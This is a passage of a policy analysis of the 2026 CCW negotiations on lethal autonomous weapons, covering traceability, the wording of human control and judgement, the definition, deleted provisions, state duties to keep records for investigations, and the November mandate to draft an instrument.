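They proposed adding one sentence to the paragraph on investigations, recommending that states keep operational logs or similar records detailed enough to let them "recount and review the functioning" of the weapons. A navy could follow this recommendation without an agreed definition of traceability. The state would hold the records itself, so it would not have to show them to an enemy. That should also have reassured Türkiye, which stated for the record two days later that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

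However, the sentence covers only how the weapon functioned, and a log of that would not show what the supervisor saw on the screen or what the commander knew beforehand. After the Vincennes shoot-down, investigators had good data on the aircraft's altitude but only testimony about what people had told the captain. A better version of the sentence would also cover the human decisions.

The Chair did not mention the proposal when he presented his next draft. He said he had cut the paragraph on investigations to its essentials to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. If the two institutions read the text correctly, removing the terms weakened traceability far more than the other three qualities, which other provisions still partly covered.

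### Which word comes first

The group also argued for days about whether "control" should come before or after "human judgement". The December 2025 text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That was already a compromise, since Austria and Belgium would have preferred the older demand for "meaningful" control, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase altogether, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The July 2026 draft used "human judgement and control", and in August the Chair suggested "control and human judgement".

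In the first order, "human" describes both nouns, but in the second it clearly describes only judgement. Pakistan warned that people might then think a machine could control itself. The United Nations transcript of 1 September suggests the worry was realistic, since Britain described human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that may be needed, and Finland said that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack. The Chair's next sentence partly addressed Pakistan's concern by specifying that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly.

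Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase encouraged readers to infer a duty of continuous human control. It argued that people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan the mission and activate it. An underwater vehicle with good orders is a fair example of this approach.

Singapore made a similar argument against a compromise proposed by Ireland, under which people would keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its example was air defence, where it said threats arrive within seconds and a person could not intervene meaningfully. The timings for close-in guns support this claim.

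Norway replied that the Irish wording did not mean constant control. It read the wording to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. The gun can meet this requirement fairly well, because the judgement comes when the crew switches it on. The requirement is harder to meet under water, where a ceasefire may begin while the vehicle is out of contact. A navy that accepted Norway's reading would have to make the vehicle check for messages more often, or not let it attack while submerged.

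The United States proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack "to the extent feasible". The qualifier allows for cases where operators may be unable to reach a weapon because it is submerged or its link is jammed. But a navy could also make intervention infeasible by building a weapon without a receiver. The qualifier would work better if officials had to justify such a design before approving it.

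Britain argued that control extends over a weapon's whole life. In its view, human judgement must implement the law, but governance, training and limits on the system help give that judgement effect, and a text covering only one moment would leave them out. The Gettysburg investigation supports this view, because much of what went wrong that night began with weeks of faulty equipment and missed training. But when control is spread over so many people, each of them can blame someone else. Preventing that would require a record of who decided what at each stage.

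The ICRC's position is probably the most useful to a reviewer. It said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. A reviewer can then ask, for example, what effects the commander expected and which limits on area, time and targets were meant to prevent other effects. The mission orders should contain the answers, even if the weapon was out of contact when it fired.

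Panama and Bangladesh were more concerned with responsibility. Panama said that human control was necessary to determine who would be legally responsible for a violation. Bangladesh argued that if software separates decision-makers from the consequences of force, it becomes harder to attribute unlawful acts to anyone, and the law deters less. It did not want commanders or programmers to be automatically liable, but it argued that autonomy should never become "a legal shield". This argument supports keeping records at least as much as it supports either word order, because a court that knows a human was in control still needs evidence of who that was and what they knew.

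Pakistan also distinguished between requiring care and requiring the capacity to act. If the rule requires only care, a diligent commander has met it, whatever the weapon was capable of. If it requires the capacity to act, the commander must also have had some means of constraining the weapon. After an accident, a reviewer would look for evidence of care in the briefing papers and evidence of capacity in the test results and communication logs.

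The new word order prevailed. Türkiye's statement on the last day refers to "control and human judgment" throughout the text, and adds that the words create no new legal standard. Later accounts word the phrase differently. Human Rights Watch writes that the report affirms the need for "human control and judgment", which restores the meaning that Pakistan wanted. The Chair presented the report a week later, and the software-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, gives the phrase as "controlling human judgment", apparently a transcription error.

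### What the definition covers

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes the weapons to which all this applies. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026).

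Before the adoption, the Chair recorded the group's understanding that a system's capability determines whether it meets the definition, whatever its designers intended. A gun built to destroy missiles can therefore qualify if it can also kill the crew of an aircraft. Like the American Directive 3000.09, the Chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have chosen and a class of targets from which the weapon selects. The definition therefore covers an underwater vehicle ordered to sink any submarine of a certain type.

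Earlier drafts used the term "functionally integrated" components. The Chair thought the new wording meant the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, computers and weapons, different sensors may find the target in different attacks, so the components that make up the weapon can change. Sari is mainly concerned with what lawyers would then have to review in advance. Investigators would have a related problem, because they would first need to establish which components had taken part in an attack. They might not be able to do so without a record of the data each component sent and received.

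### What else went, and what stayed

The table compares the December 2025 text with what became of some of its other provisions.

| Provision | December 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with an exception for training and countermeasures | The Chair removed it on 3 September |
| Kinds of target | Military objects only | Gone by the July draft |
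| Number of attacks a weapon may make by itself | One of the listed ways to limit its effects | The Chair suggested deleting it in August |
| Ethical considerations | People must give them due regard | Gone from the adopted report |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both, as well as in use | References gone from the adopted report |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | Narrower in the adopted report |

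The Chair had a reasonable case for removing the first provision. Some states would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. South Korea, Sweden and others had also asked for an exception for research.

The ICRC wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars. This limit would have mattered a good deal at sea. A civilian ferry that carries soldiers may be a lawful target for a time, but it may have gone back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. Under the ICRC's proposed rule, an autonomous weapon could not attack the ferry, so nobody would have to reconstruct who was aboard at the time.

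The deleted limit on the number of attacks would also have helped. Norway argued that requiring fresh authorisation after a set number of attacks keeps the results close to what the commander intended. The requirement also gives people a chance to notice a mistake before the weapon repeats it. Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit restored, while Denmark welcomed its removal.

Accounts differ on how much the report narrowed its reference to law. Human Rights Watch says the report now covers only IHL. The Chair described it as covering international law applicable in armed conflict, which is wider. In the debate, Ukraine had listed maritime law among the other applicable rules. The difference could affect, for example, whether a later instrument deals with an uncrewed vessel's duty to rescue people.

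The remaining text is still substantial. According to the Chair's summary, the report affirms that IHL applies and contains related prohibitions. It requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. It also includes measures on responsibility and risk reduction, based on a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects. States must still review new weapons in accordance with their legal obligations. The ICRC had also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the July draft already lacked one.

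### Do states already have to keep records?

The removal of traceability would matter less if existing law already obliged states to keep the evidence an investigation needs. Delegations disagreed even about whether states have a legal duty to investigate. Pakistan and Ukraine regarded the duty as part of customary law. The United States said the draft paragraph on investigations turned good practice into an obligation, and India took a similar view.

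States clearly have some duty to investigate. The 1949 Geneva Conventions oblige them to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches and bring them before their own courts. Additional Protocol I requires commanders in the states that have joined it to report breaches to the authorities. Neither the Conventions nor the Protocol specifies what a weapon should record.

The duty to keep records is arguably implied. A promise to investigate means little if a state can equip itself with weapons that leave no evidence. Without records, nobody can tell whether commanders met their duties to take precautions and to call off unlawful attacks. Pakistan makes a similar argument when it treats traceability as a condition of effective investigation.

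Against this, states have long investigated attacks with whatever evidence was available, and when CCW members have wanted records, they have written an explicit duty to keep them. Amended Protocol II requires them to record where they lay mines on land, and Protocol V requires them to record their use of explosive ordnance as far as practicable. These requirements exist mainly to help people clear the ground afterwards, so they do not prove that no other recording duty exists, but they make it harder to derive a detailed one from general principles.

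On the most defensible reading, a state must preserve relevant evidence once it has a credible allegation to investigate. A duty to create that evidence beforehand is much more doubtful. The difference is large for naval weapons because many logs are lost with the vessel. A navy that never arranged for a copy would then have nothing to preserve. If the only witnesses drowned, there might also be no credible allegation to trigger the duty.

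An explicit rule would therefore add to existing law. It would also be easier to defend than some other proposals, because it would not prohibit any weapon or require anyone to intervene in an attack. The CCW's own protocols are a precedent for it.

### The November compromise

Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted over 70, of which 66 were CCW members. After the September session the total was 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, a majority. Halfway through the CCW's Review Conference in November, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. This figure is not directly comparable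 with the others, because a state may be open to a treaty without being ready to negotiate one.

A majority was not enough under the consensus rule. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, Jurist reported. Member states instead gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They left the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until after the drafting.

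The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing international humanitarian law governs these weapons. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol, arguing that existing humanitarian law was not designed for automated targeting.

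The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not resolve the outstanding issues. The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now draft an instrument, not just its elements. But states that oppose a treaty can negotiate over every sentence and then refuse to make the instrument binding.

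The postponement may make it easier to include a sentence on keeping logs, because states that would reject a binding duty might accept the sentence while the legal form is undecided. The two institutions' proposal also used only "should". To add it to the text, supporters will need every member state to agree, including those that objected to "traceable" in September.
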